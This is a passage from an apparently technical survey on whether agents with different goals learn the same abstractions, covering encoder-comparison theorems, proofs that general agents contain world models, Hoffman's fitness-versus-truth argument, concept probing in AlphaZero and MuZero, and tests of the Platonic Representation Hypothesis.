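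For the converse, suppose an agent can't compute $\phi'$ from $\phi$. We need to find a goal for which $\phi'$ is better. Suppose also that the agent has one action for each signal of $\phi'$. Each policy then gives a list of probabilities, one for every combination of situation and action, which we can treat as a point in space. The points that an agent can reach with $\phi$ form a convex set, because it can choose randomly between policies. Now consider an agent that has $\phi'$ and always takes the action assigned to its signal. Its point lies outside the set, since an agent that matched it using $\phi$ would have computed $\phi'$. A flat surface therefore separates the point from the set, which means there are weights $u(x,a)$ for which this agent's weighted total is higher than any total that an agent can reach with $\phi$. If these weights are the utility function, $\phi'$ is better.

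By the theorem, one partition is at least as good as another for every goal exactly when it refines the other. The grid's columns and rows don't refine each other, so neither partition is at least as good as the other for every goal. The table gives the chance that an agent in a random cell can correctly name its column or its row. The six mirror classes come from the corner reward and merge each cell with its reflection across the diagonal.

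| What the agent knows | Information in bits | Names its column | Names its row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Column | 1.58 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Row | 1.58 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Mirror class | 2.50 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Cell | 3.17 | 1 | 1 |

The mirror classes carry more information than the columns, but an agent that has to name its column does worse with them. One encoder is at least as good as another for every goal only if it includes the other's information, and carrying more information doesn't guarantee that. Only the full list of cells is at least as good as every other encoder for every goal.

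Agents agree more if their goals can concern only part of the world. In that case, as in the Gooder Regulator argument, the smallest encoder that serves every goal groups together observations that lead to the same posterior. The post by paulom adds that the signal only needs to indicate which posterior applies, because the probabilities can be built into the agent's policy. With fewer signals, no single encoder is best for all goals.

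A shared world can produce agreement at smaller sizes too. Suppose a machine offers ten prizes and has two dials, one with four settings and one with five. To get a prize, an agent has to ask for it and name the current setting of either dial. A correct answer for the four-setting dial works 99% of the time, and a correct answer for the five-setting dial always works. Whichever prize it wants, an agent with four signals should track the four-setting dial, and an agent with five should track the five-setting dial. Agents with different goals therefore keep the same information if they have the same number of signals, but an agent with four signals and an agent with five may keep no information in common.

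In a variant of this example, the second dial has ten settings, one for each prize. Naming the first dial still works 99% of the time, but an agent can be certain of its prize if the second dial points to it. With four signals, all agents again track the first dial. With a fifth, each agent singles out a situation in which it can be certain of its own prize, so agents with different goals make different choices. They still agree on the main distinction, and the details on which they differ can raise their chances by at most one percentage point. One would hope for this pattern if natural abstractions are to be useful, although paulom designed this world to produce it.

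### From all goals to most

One agent with an unusual goal is enough to prevent unanimous agreement, so a weaker question is which encoders most agents would prefer. Counting the agents that prefer each encoder doesn't always give a ranking, because majority preferences can form a cycle, as they can in elections, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The same analysis therefore compares encoders by their average value and by their chance of being the best available. It calculates both over distributions of goals that have some symmetry, meaning that certain relabellings of situations or outcomes don't change how likely a goal is.

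If every result an agent can achieve with $\phi'$ is also achievable with $\phi$ after some such relabelling, then $\phi$ is at least as good as $\phi'$ on average. The proof sums each encoder's values over all relabellings of a goal. It pairs these values so that each relabelling appears once for each encoder and $\phi$ never has the lower value in a pair.

When the distribution treats all situations alike, only the sizes of the classes matter. Columns and rows tie, and so do all 280 ways of dividing nine cells into three classes of three, including the scattered ones. But the mirror classes now beat the columns, because they consist of three single cells and three pairs, and joining each single cell to a pair gives three classes of three. An agent that has to name its class in a randomly chosen division is right 57% of the time on average when it knows its column and 75% when it knows its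 mirror class. Comparing encoders on most goals therefore ranks some that Blackwell's theorem leaves unranked, but it doesn't single out the columns as natural.

For agents with different goals to favour the same information, the world has to make some information more useful than the rest. Suppose a grid has twelve levers, each with a different outcome. Ten work only if the agent names its current column, and two work only if it names its current row. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that most wants one of the ten outcomes should learn its column, and one that most wants either of the other two should learn its row. If every outcome, including nothing happening, is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, five times as many agents will prefer to know the column as the row. Agents that most want nothing to happen don't need to know either.

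A general theorem of this kind applies when the results achievable with one encoder contain $k$ suitably separate copies of those achievable with another. The first encoder is then at least $k$ times as likely as the second to be best while the other isn't. The theorem doesn't limit how often both are best, as they are for the agents that want nothing to happen.

This argument closely follows Alexander Turner's work on power-seeking, which defines the power of a state as the value an agent could achieve from there with its best policy, averaged over many possible goals. For most goals, it is better to move to states with more power, much as people with very different plans want money. Choosing an encoder and then a policy is itself a two-step decision problem, and an encoder that gives control over more outcomes leads to a state with more power. The tendency to prefer certain information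 is therefore a special case of the tendency to seek power.

The result depends on how goals are distributed, and there is no reason to expect a real training process to treat all outcomes alike. The model also counts signals but not the computation needed to produce or use them, so it can't be used to test Wentworth's claim that natural concepts take little computation to use. It also has no notion of distance or time, which the gas argument needs. In paulom's view, the model establishes only a weak and even obvious form of the hypothesis, that most agents find some abstractions more useful than others. Showing that most agents settle on a small number of abstractions would require identifying the features of real environments that make them do so.

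## Whether a wide range of goals forces an accurate model of the world

Comparing encoders shows which information would help agents with various goals, but not what a capable agent must have learned. Another approach is to infer what an agent has learned from its success at many different goals. The choices it makes to achieve them may together reveal so much about the world that the agent must have learned how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. If the theorem applies to capable agents in general, they should all have learned the same facts about where their actions lead, whatever their goals.

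### Goals made of steps

The environment in the theorem is an MDP without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state.

The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. The simplest goals are to take a certain action or to be in a certain set of states, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest alternative.

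The agent need not be optimal. For every goal up to depth $n$, it must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. If the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 has to achieve it at least 30% of the time. The theorem says that anyone who knows the policy of such an agent can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with

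$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, the bound is 0.1 if the agent never fails at goals up to depth 51, and about 0.14 if its failure rate is 0.5. Longer goals can make up for frequent failure. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the bound is again 0.1 at depth 501.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose the centre cell of the grid is icy, so a move right from it succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place. We want to discover this from the agent's choices, so we ask it to attempt the move 25 times and give it two ways to win. It wins if its first action is "up" and at most $k$ attempts succeed, or if its first action is "down" and more than $k$ succeed.

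The agent can always return to the centre for another attempt, and nothing it does on the way changes the odds, so only the first action matters. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one for the move and one for its outcome, so the depth is 51, including the first action.

The agent should bet on more than $k$ successes when $k$ is small, and on at most $k$ when $k$ is large. An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes. Here 12 or fewer successes are as likely as 13 or more, so it switches at 12 or 13. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose an option that is only half as likely as the other, so it can switch anywhere from 11 to 14, which gives estimates from 0.44 to 0.56. The largest errors, 0.02 and 0.06, are well below the bounds of 0.1 and 0.14 because the general bound also has to cover less favorable cases.

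Without ice, every outcome on the grid is certain, so $P(1-P)$ and the bound are both zero. A single attempt is then enough. An agent with any failure rate below 1 never chooses an option that cannot succeed, so its choices on goals of depth 3 reveal exactly where every move leads.

Rare outcomes are harder to detect. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself, even if the agent never fails. In 25 attempts, the rare outcome most likely never occurs, so on these goals an optimal agent bets the same way as an agent that thinks the outcome is impossible. The two agents' bets first differ at 69 attempts, or depth 139. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that sometimes fail, or that handle only goals of limited depth, may not need to learn some rare transitions. This could matter a great deal if the rare outcome is harmful, such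 as a fall down the stairs.

A second theorem shows that agents with only immediate goals don't need a model. If such an agent presses "right" to reach the next cell, we can infer that no other action is more likely to get it there, but not how likely "right" is to work. The same choice would be optimal in a world where all four actions reached the cell with the same probability, whether that was 0.01 or 1, so the agent's choices put no limit on any single transition probability.

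### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each length of record, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

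At every length of training and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The procedure worked anyway, and it recovered more accurate models from agents that could handle longer goals with a low average failure rate. Going beyond depth 100 hardly reduced the error, which suggests that most of the remaining error came from the agents' incomplete knowledge.

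However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the records, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find a model known to be there. It doesn't test the more surprising implication, that agents trained without a model learn one anyway.

The theorem covers such agents, but only in a limited sense, because it concerns information in the policy. It would apply equally to an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that an agent uses its model to plan, although they hope people could extract such models to check whether an agent's plans are safe. Two agents could also store the same facts in forms that neither could translate in practice, which was one of Chan and colleagues' objections to the theorems about natural abstractions.

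### Simpler bets, random choices and hidden states

The bets in the original proof are extremely complicated goals. With 25 attempts, the two options together list $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sequences of successes and failures. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that much simpler goals are enough. The agent only has to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures.

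Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.2. The probability of seven failures in a row is about 0.21, and of eight about 0.17. An optimal agent therefore prefers the goal of seven straight failures to the goal of one success, but prefers one success to eight straight failures. An observer can infer from these two choices alone that the probability of success is between 0.188 and 0.203. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks roughly as $\log n/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the original bound.

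Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. Their failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always does at least half as well as possible and reveals nothing. The bound is also looser, rising from 0.1 to about 0.18 for a transition with probability 0.5, an agent that never fails, and goals of depth 51.

The result still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that acts at random eventually makes every attempt they require, and only the opening bet requires knowledge. A blind agent that always bets well must therefore know the odds, although it may never find out whether it has won.

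This holds only because the goals refer to the real states. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to observations and all states looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A deadline or a penalty for delay might also invalidate the result, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

### Goals that mention only columns

The original theorem likewise depends on what goals can refer to. It starts from a fixed list of states, and its goals can refer to any individual state on that list. Suppose instead that an agent's goals can refer only to actions and columns, as in "reach the right column, then return to the left one, then press up". Richens and colleagues don't discuss this case, but one can infer the result from their definitions.

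Whether the agent achieves such a goal depends only on which columns it visits and which actions it takes. On the original grid, without ice, the agent can therefore plan for all these goals, however deep, using only the three column classes that bisimulation finds, and no other agent can do better. It could believe that "up" moves it down and still never fail. The theorem applies to the three-state problem, so one can recover from the agent's choices exactly how each action changes its column, but not necessarily anything about rows.

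An agent whose goals depend only on rows needs a different three-state model. Each agent can perform perfectly on its own goals, even at unlimited depth, without the other's model. Like a value equivalent model, each agent's model can be wrong about anything that agent's goals don't depend on.

Whether a wide range of goals forces an accurate model depends on the structure of the grid as well as on the goals. An agent whose goals are defined only by columns still has to know about rows if it needs a key from the top row. A goal can therefore require knowledge of features outside its definition, but only if they affect the features that define it.

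So the theorem gives less support to convergence than the paper's title suggests. Agents whose goals can refer to the same states must learn the same facts about those states, but the theorem doesn't explain why their goals would refer to them. The agents also agree because each must learn all the probabilities, apart from some rare ones, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that agents will agree on which details to leave out.

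*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that need to do well only on average over a chosen set of tests. In each test, the agent bets for or against a prediction about what it will observe after certain actions. Suppose a prediction has an 80% chance of coming true after one history and a 20% chance after another, and both histories end with the same observation. After either history, the wrong bet wins 20% of the time and the right bet wins 80%, so the wrong bet has a 75% loss relative to the right one. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must bet the same way after both, so its average loss is 37.5%. An agent with a smaller average loss must therefore have a memory that distinguishes them.

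These bets show only whether the agent treats a prediction as more or less than 50% likely. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the prediction and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeats this with different odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that makes no mistakes, the typical error is at most 0.05.

Nayebi also proves that two agents divide histories into the same classes, apart from the names of the classes, if both do almost perfectly on the same tests and neither remembers more than the tests require. The result doesn't cover agents with different tests. For example, an agent tested on columns would group histories by column, so its classes would differ from those of an agent tested on rows. Nayebi therefore calls necessity "task-relative" and notes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that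 its goals never test.

An agent's abilities also limit what it has to know. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents that are competent only with actions that reliably have their intended effect, such as grasping a block within reach. These agents need an accurate model only of those actions.

A partial model can even be an advantage. Khetarpal and colleagues used a language model to predict the results of a simulated robot's actions in a task that required moving three blocks together. When the search considered every action, it found no rewarding state within its budget of four simulations. When the language model first picked out the feasible actions, the robot finished the task in five steps on average. The results cover only four runs, and the improvement came partly from searching fewer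 actions.

### One goal in many environments

An agent with a single goal may still need a broad model if its environment keeps changing. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and must do well after many kinds of change to its environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment with uncertain effects.

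The proof again relies on finding the point at which a decision switches. Suppose a doctor only has to guess whether a patient is ill, and 20% of patients are. The best guess is "healthy". Now an outbreak infects a random fraction $q$ of all patients. The doctor should switch to "ill" once more than half of them are ill, which happens when $q$ passes 0.375, because $0.375+0.625\times0.2=0.5$. Anyone who sees when the doctor switches can work out the original 20%. Repeating this while fixing other variables, such as age or diet, reveals how they influence the illness.

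Richens and Everitt prove that the decisions of an agent that always adapts perfectly reveal a complete causal model of everything that influences its goal. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable affects how much the outcome varies but not its average. If the agent makes small mistakes, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to those mistakes, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. In experiments on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, the errors increased as the agent's performance got worse.

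The model covers only the causes of the agent's goal. The column agent's row isn't among these causes, so a result of this kind would not require the agent to learn about rows. Strictly speaking, the proof doesn't apply to the grid, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. A diagnosis satisfies this assumption, but a move changes the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

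Within those limits, adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Richens and colleagues explain in their later paper that transition probabilities generally don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent may plan well knowing only that low barometer readings and storms occur together. To predict what will happen after someone tampers with the barometer, it needs to know that the reading doesn't cause the storm.

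### Does evolution favour accurate perception?

A similar dispute concerns the senses. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection tunes perception to fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, and not to truth. *Objects of consciousness* compares a perceived lion to a blue, rectangular icon on a computer desktop. The icon helps the user work with a file, but the file is neither blue nor rectangular. *Fusions of Consciousness* goes further and rejects the common belief that seeing the truth must make an organism fitter.

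The case rests partly on simulations of evolutionary games that Justin Mark, Brian Marion and Hoffman published in 2010. Different ways of perceiving competed, and each spread or died out according to the payoffs it brought. In these games, perception tuned to payoffs could drive accurate perception to extinction.

Suppose the water in a pool has a level from 1 to 9, with each level equally likely, and an animal can drink safely only at levels 4, 5 and 6. It chooses between two pools, and its eyes can send only two signals. If one signal covers the safe levels and the other covers the rest, the animal finds safe water whenever either pool has it, which is 5/9 of the time. If the signals must follow the order of the levels, with one for lower levels and the other for higher ones, it finds safe water at most 4/9 of the time. Selection therefore favours the first kind of eyes, which send the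 same signal for a nearly empty pool and a full one.

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* generalizes this by proving that payoff functions almost never preserve structures in the world, such as the order of amounts. For example, if a resource comes in ten amounts and each can have any of ten payoffs, only about one in 108,000 of the possible payoff functions never falls as the amount rises. This proportion tends to zero as the number of amounts grows.

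This calculation treats all payoff functions as equally likely. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* defends this as the standard unbiased choice and says that anyone who prefers another must justify it. One obvious justification is that similar amounts of water usually have similar effects on an animal, while most of the functions counted jump randomly from one amount to the next. A better objection to the theorem is that it considers one payoff function at a time, while most animals need many things.

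Suppose the animal needs to drink half the time and otherwise needs a deep pool to hide in, with a level of 7 or more. If its eyes are tuned to drinking, it finds a deep pool 4/9 of the time, so it succeeds half the time overall. If its eyes instead separate levels 7 to 9 from the rest, which respects the true order, it also succeeds half the time, so ignoring the order no longer gives an advantage. With three signals, the best eyes distinguish low, middle and high levels, and the animal succeeds 5/9 of the time at each task.

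In evolutionary simulations published in 2022, Marlene Berke and co-workers found that the difference between the fittest perception and accurate perception disappeared as the number of goals increased. The simulated organisms had a fixed perceptual system that had to serve several independent goals, much as a person may look at a stick as firewood or as a weapon. The result depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes, because an organism that could change its perception for each goal could ignore whatever didn't matter for that goal.

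Hoffman's position is also compatible with the theorem about general agents, because "accurate" means different things in the two debates. An organism that saw each cell of the grid as a different colour, with the colours in no particular order, would not perceive the grid's layout. It could still learn which colour follows which after each move, and so achieve any goal the theorem covers.

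## What networks trained on different objectives have in common

Theorems about general agents establish what can be inferred from an agent's choices, but not which concepts a trained network uses internally. One could test whether those concepts depend on the objective by training copies of the same network on the same data with different objectives, such as the column and row rewards, and comparing what information each copy keeps. Few studies do this. Most examine a single network, or compare networks that differ in data and architecture as well as objective.

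### Chess networks trained only to win

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and its only reward was the outcome of each game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its network for human concepts, such as king safety and material, the total worth of a side's pieces. They expressed each concept as a formula that scores a position, and took many of these formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. For every layer of the network, at many stages of AlphaZero's training, they trained a linear probe to predict this score from a weighted sum of the layer's activity.

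Many of the concepts could be read from AlphaZero's network much more accurately than from the raw board or an untrained network. Most became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and within the first ten of the network's 20 layers. The relative piece values implied by its evaluations also settled close to those in chess books. A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract the information from the network, but not that the network uses it.

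AlphaZero arrived at human concepts without human teachers, but this is weak evidence for natural abstractions. AlphaZero and human players have the same goal on the same board, so their concepts should overlap even if the reward alone determines them. McGrath and colleagues repeated the training several times but never changed the objective.

McGrath and colleagues also found signs of divergence. Late in training, Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to read from AlphaZero. When they broke the later layers' activity down into recurring patterns, without reference to human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline with depth in a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human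 concepts with up to 85% accuracy and its deeper layers with only 50–65%. This study also covered a single network with a single objective.

Networks can differ even when they are trained on the same objective. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of AlphaZero's four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply nearly as high a probability. All four runs used the same objective, architecture and training method. These are preferences for moves rather than concepts, but they show that training can arbitrarily favor one option when the alternatives earn about the same reward.

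Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected in a position with worse lines that it rejected. They looked for a direction that involved as few of the network's units as possible and along which activity was higher at every step of the selected line.

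This produces many directions, some of which describe familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether the direction was easier to reconstruct from the network's activity in AlphaZero's own games than from its activity in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

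Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left a small weakness in Black's position that made a later queen sacrifice work.

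| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. There were only four players, and all received the same kind of teaching, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves.

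The study again involved one network and one objective. It still suggests that learners with the same goal can form different concepts, since the grandmasters also wanted to win. This fits the weaker form of convergence that Chan, Lang and Jenner described, in which capable learners can pick up each other's abstractions from a few examples but don't necessarily use them already.

### Decoding MuZero's imagined positions

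MuZero is a better test of what a reward requires, because nothing in its training objective makes its hidden states resemble the board or the screen. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and three Atari games, each time adding a decoder network that learned to reconstruct the observation from the hidden state.

In the board games, the decoder placed the stones accurately in positions like those from recent play. In Atari, it reproduced the general scene but often lost small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout, and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. Decoded images of predicted future states grew worse with each step. The boards were clear for a few moves but blurry after 20, though the positions roughly followed the real game even when MuZero predicted all of it from the first move. In Atari, the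 decoded sequences followed the real game for five predicted steps, the number MuZero uses in training, but diverged from it over longer sequences.

A detail missing from the decoded pictures may still be in the hidden state. The pictures omit the ball, but a player that lost track of it could hardly score in Breakout, and this agent averaged about 359 points. The hidden state probably does contain the ball's position, and the decoder leaves the ball out because it covers too few pixels to affect the decoder's error much. A detail that does appear in the pictures may also be irrelevant to play. The decoder's errors helped train the hidden states, so they may contain the detail only because it reduced those errors.

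Guei and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the weight of reconstruction in training, with the game and architecture fixed. In Breakout, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong at low weights and much better at high ones. Scores ranged from 331 to 384 without a clear trend, so the agent played about as well whether or not its hidden states could be decoded into a good picture, as value equivalence would predict. Of the network experiments described here, this one comes closest to varying only the objective, although each agent generated its own data by playing. But it varied the weight of an extra objective and left the game's reward unchanged, so it can't show whether agents with different rewards would keep different information.

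In Gomoku, they also decoded positions from inside MuZero's search, which sometimes continues after the game is over. In one case, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the estimated value still favoured Black. The value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, although the decoded images of these impossible positions were blurry. So the hidden state can preserve who won even when the decoder can no longer recover a clear board from it.

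### Do large networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and co-workers proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in objective, data and type of input. The main evidence was that more capable language models match vision models more closely in which items from a set of captioned images they represent as most alike.

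One argument for the hypothesis is that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. In the grid, for example, the nine cells can be partitioned in 21,147 ways. A learner that needs only the column reward can use any of the 125 partitions that keep the three columns apart (the cells within each column can be grouped in five ways, and 5 × 5 × 5 = 125). Only one of these also keeps the rows apart, so learners that must handle both the column and row rewards have to use the same partition.

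This argument for convergence applies to learners that share many tasks, not to learners with different narrow goals. The only partition that suits both a column agent and a row agent is the one that keeps every cell separate, and neither agent needs it. Even learners with the same partition can arrange its classes differently, so whether two networks count as similar depends on how similarity is measured.

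Researchers mostly use two measures. Both start by giving the same inputs, or matched pairs such as an image and its caption, to both networks. Neighbour overlap takes the $k$ inputs that each network places closest to a given input, and calculates the average fraction the two lists share. A high overlap shows that the networks treat the same inputs as most alike, but not that they agree about how far apart anything is. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two networks' representations of each input, with the average subtracted, it is

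$$\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high CKA shows that the two overall arrangements are similar up to rotation and scale, but it can hide differences in detail.

The grid shows how much the two measures can differ. The table compares three pairs of imaginary networks, using each cell's two nearest neighbours.

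| Networks compared | Neighbour overlap | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Both merge each column, but one places the columns on a line as left, middle, right and the other as middle, left, right | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both use the column and row features, but one gives columns 10% more weight and the other gives rows 10% more | 0 | 0.98 |
| One keeps only columns and the other only rows | 0 | 0 |

The first two networks make exactly the same distinctions but have a low CKA. The second pair has almost the same overall arrangement, but the slight difference in weights changes every cell's nearest neighbours. The third pair is the only one in which the two networks ignore different things.

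### Tests of the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can appear more alike by chance, both because their representations have more dimensions and because they have more layers. If two networks' features are independent Gaussian noise with $d$ dimensions, their CKA on $n$ inputs is about $d/(n+d)$, which is one half when there are as many dimensions as inputs. Chance has much less effect on neighbour overlap, whose expected value for unrelated networks is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

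To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that they no longer matched the other's, and recalculated the score many times. If a study reported the best match between layers, they repeated that search after each shuffle. They counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all of the shuffled ones. After this correction, the increase in similarity with network size largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures. The representations of vision and language models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

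This suggests that networks converge only locally, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that global convergence remains an open question. Calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a real trend, because the chance level it subtracts rises with the number of dimensions a network effectively uses. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the networks, and prepared the data as Huh and co-workers had, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign.

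They also explain at least part of why another study found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs. With more inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the measure tests agreement on finer differences.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) seems to challenge the hypothesis more directly. It compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.864 for untrained models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture, not learning.

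The untrained models' score may be due to chance rather than even a shared architecture. Models of this size typically represent each word with a few thousand numbers, and by the formula above, unrelated random features with 4,096 dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.84 on 800 problems. Training usually concentrates a network's activity in fewer directions, which lowers the CKA expected by chance. So the comparison gives good reason to distrust uncalibrated CKA, but it doesn't show that training makes models less alike. Trained models scored higher on two smaller sets, at 0.830 on problems most models solved and 0.897 on problems most failed. But each set has only about 200 problems, so the CKA expected by chance should also be higher.

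Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe on one model's activity to predict whether that model's answer was correct. On other models, the probe was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant part of a model's activity changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers. Two models can therefore contain the same information without relying on it. The models differed in data, architecture and training recipe, so the study can't isolate the effect of the objective either.

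*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why similarity scores are not enough to establish what a network represents. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs when they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. We can't tell from its causes alone whether it represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents both dogs and badly lit horses. Finding the same pattern in two networks doesn't tell us what the pattern represents either. Landau and Keren recommend looking at what a representation helps the network to do, so what it represents depends partly on the task.

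### What the objective changes

In a simplified mathematical model of contrastive learning, Shi and colleagues proved that, with enough data, two learners that use different objectives to learn the same relation between inputs produce the same order of distances, such as which of two inputs is closer to a third, but not the same distances. This is a controlled comparison of objectives, at least in theory, but both objectives are ways of learning the same relation, like two methods of training an agent on the column reward. Several of the paper's predictions also failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions.

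Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give objectives a larger role in their explanation. They model an object's representation as a sum of its attributes, such as "animal" or "red". The attributes depend only on the object, but the weight a network gives each one depends on the network's data, architecture and objective. Objects that share many attributes are close together in any good network, so an object has similar neighbours across networks, while the different weights change the overall geometry. They cite a 2024 study that found, as their model predicts, that networks with more similar objectives have more similar representations.

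The explanation assumes that the weights of an object's attributes lie within fixed limits and don't fall to zero. It works less well on the grid, where each cell shares one attribute with four others, two in its column and two in its row, so small differences in weight decide which of the four are closest. The assumption also excludes an agent that discards its row, so the model can explain how objectives change the emphasis on attributes, but it doesn't cover cases where one learner discards an attribute that another needs.

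In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) reverse the ideal experiment by keeping the objective the same and varying the input. They trained predictors with the same architecture to forecast the result of an action in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope task. Each predictor received its images through a different fixed visual encoder and had to predict that encoder's next output. Three of the encoder types were transformers, one trained by comparing views of an image, one by matching images to text and one by filling in missing patches. The fourth, ResNet, was an older convolutional network.

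Li and colleagues used one of the best-performing models as a reference and measured other models' neighbour overlap with it. In most environments, the predictors that used the other transformer encoders became more similar to the reference during training. This similarity was at least partly learned, because overlap usually fell when the predictor first transformed the encoder's output and rose again as the predictor trained. The ResNet version stayed different throughout. It also planned worse in most environments. On a block-pushing task, it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the reference model.

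The researchers also joined parts of two trained predictors with a small network that translated between them, which is called stitching. Several combinations could still plan well. This shows that one network can use another's representation after a fairly simple translation, which is stronger evidence of shared content than a high similarity score. But every predictor had to forecast a whole scene in the same environment, so their agreement doesn't indicate what agents would keep if each had to predict only its own reward.

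### What language models keep track of

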